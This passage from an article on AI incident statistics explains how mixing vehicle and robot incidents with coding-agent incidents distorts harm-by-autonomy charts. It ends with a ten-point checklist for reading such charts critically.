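Kumar and colleagues' full catalog contains 44 records of physical systems, such as robots and vehicles, that don't use generative AI. Forty-three of those records involve realized harm. Adding all 44 to the 336 records in the main analysis raises the overall harm share from 24% to 33%. If coders labelled all 44 fully autonomous, the harm share at that level would rise from 54% to 73%.

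This wouldn't show that autonomy makes coding agents dangerous. A crash leaves visible damage and often a police report, whereas security researchers publish hundreds of harmless demonstrations of software flaws. Kumar and colleagues sensibly leave physical systems out of their main analysis. Wang and colleagues' collection is mostly software, but it includes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla driver was using Autopilot. They classify the crash as high autonomy. Autopilot required the driver to supervise it, and he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes it was engaged. A coding agent that works unattended in a test folder could also be classified as high autonomy.

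Mixing these systems is reasonable in a study of how people stop paying attention to automation. But a severity chart that mixes them compares deaths with deleted files, and its result depends mainly on how many vehicle crashes the database happens to include. For readers interested in coding agents, a chart of only those agents is more useful, even if it has far fewer incidents.

### A checklist for reading a chart of incidents by autonomy level

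1. **Find out what the percentages are percentages of.** If the chart has no figures for sessions or other use at each level, it describes published incidents, not the risk of using an agent.
2. **Look for the raw counts.** Move five harmful incidents from one level to the next and recalculate. If the order changes, don't rely on it.
3. **Separate harm from demonstrations.** Compare the levels again using only incidents in real use, and check how many remain.
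4. **Read the definition of each level.** Check whether it describes the harmful action, the whole task or the product, and whether a higher number means more autonomy or less.
5. **Ask how the coders established the levels.** Codes from session logs deserve more trust than codes from news stories. It also helps if the coders didn't know how severe the incident was.
6. **Find the unknowns.** If there are none, ask what the coders did when reports failed to mention approval. If the analyst left them out, look for the highest and lowest results they would allow.
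7. **Be wary of the middle levels.** A difference between approved and supervised actions may come from unsupervised incidents in the wrong category.
8. **Check the dates.** See whether the last period is complete, whether the codebook changed, and whether the high-autonomy incidents are simply the recent ones.
9. **Check what the chart combines.** Ask for separate results for each database, and for software agents without cars and robots.
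10. **See who collected the data and from where.** Look for a commercial interest in the result, and for a version that leaves out the largest source.
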